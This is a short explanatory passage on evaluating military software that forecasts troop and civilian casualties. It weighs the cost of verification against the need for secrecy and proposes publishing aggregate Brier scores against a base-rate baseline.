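The effort involved is a weak reason not to test forecasts about a force's own troops, since the software can log its estimates automatically and the force already counts its casualties. It is a much stronger reason when the forecasts concern civilians, because investigators may have to reach a site in enemy territory and interview people there.

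Officials also have good reason for secrecy. The manual on test simulations requires them to protect reports that reveal a weakness an adversary could exploit, and an enemy could use a list of the attacks whose risks the software underestimates. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that military leaders may be inclined to classify all incident reports but urge them to consider publishing some, partly so that other armed forces can avoid the same harm.

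Analysts with security clearances can score the forecasts even if the details of individual missions have to stay secret. A force could then publish the number of forecasts, their Brier score and the score it would have got by always predicting the base rate, after a year or two if necessary, without identifying any operation.
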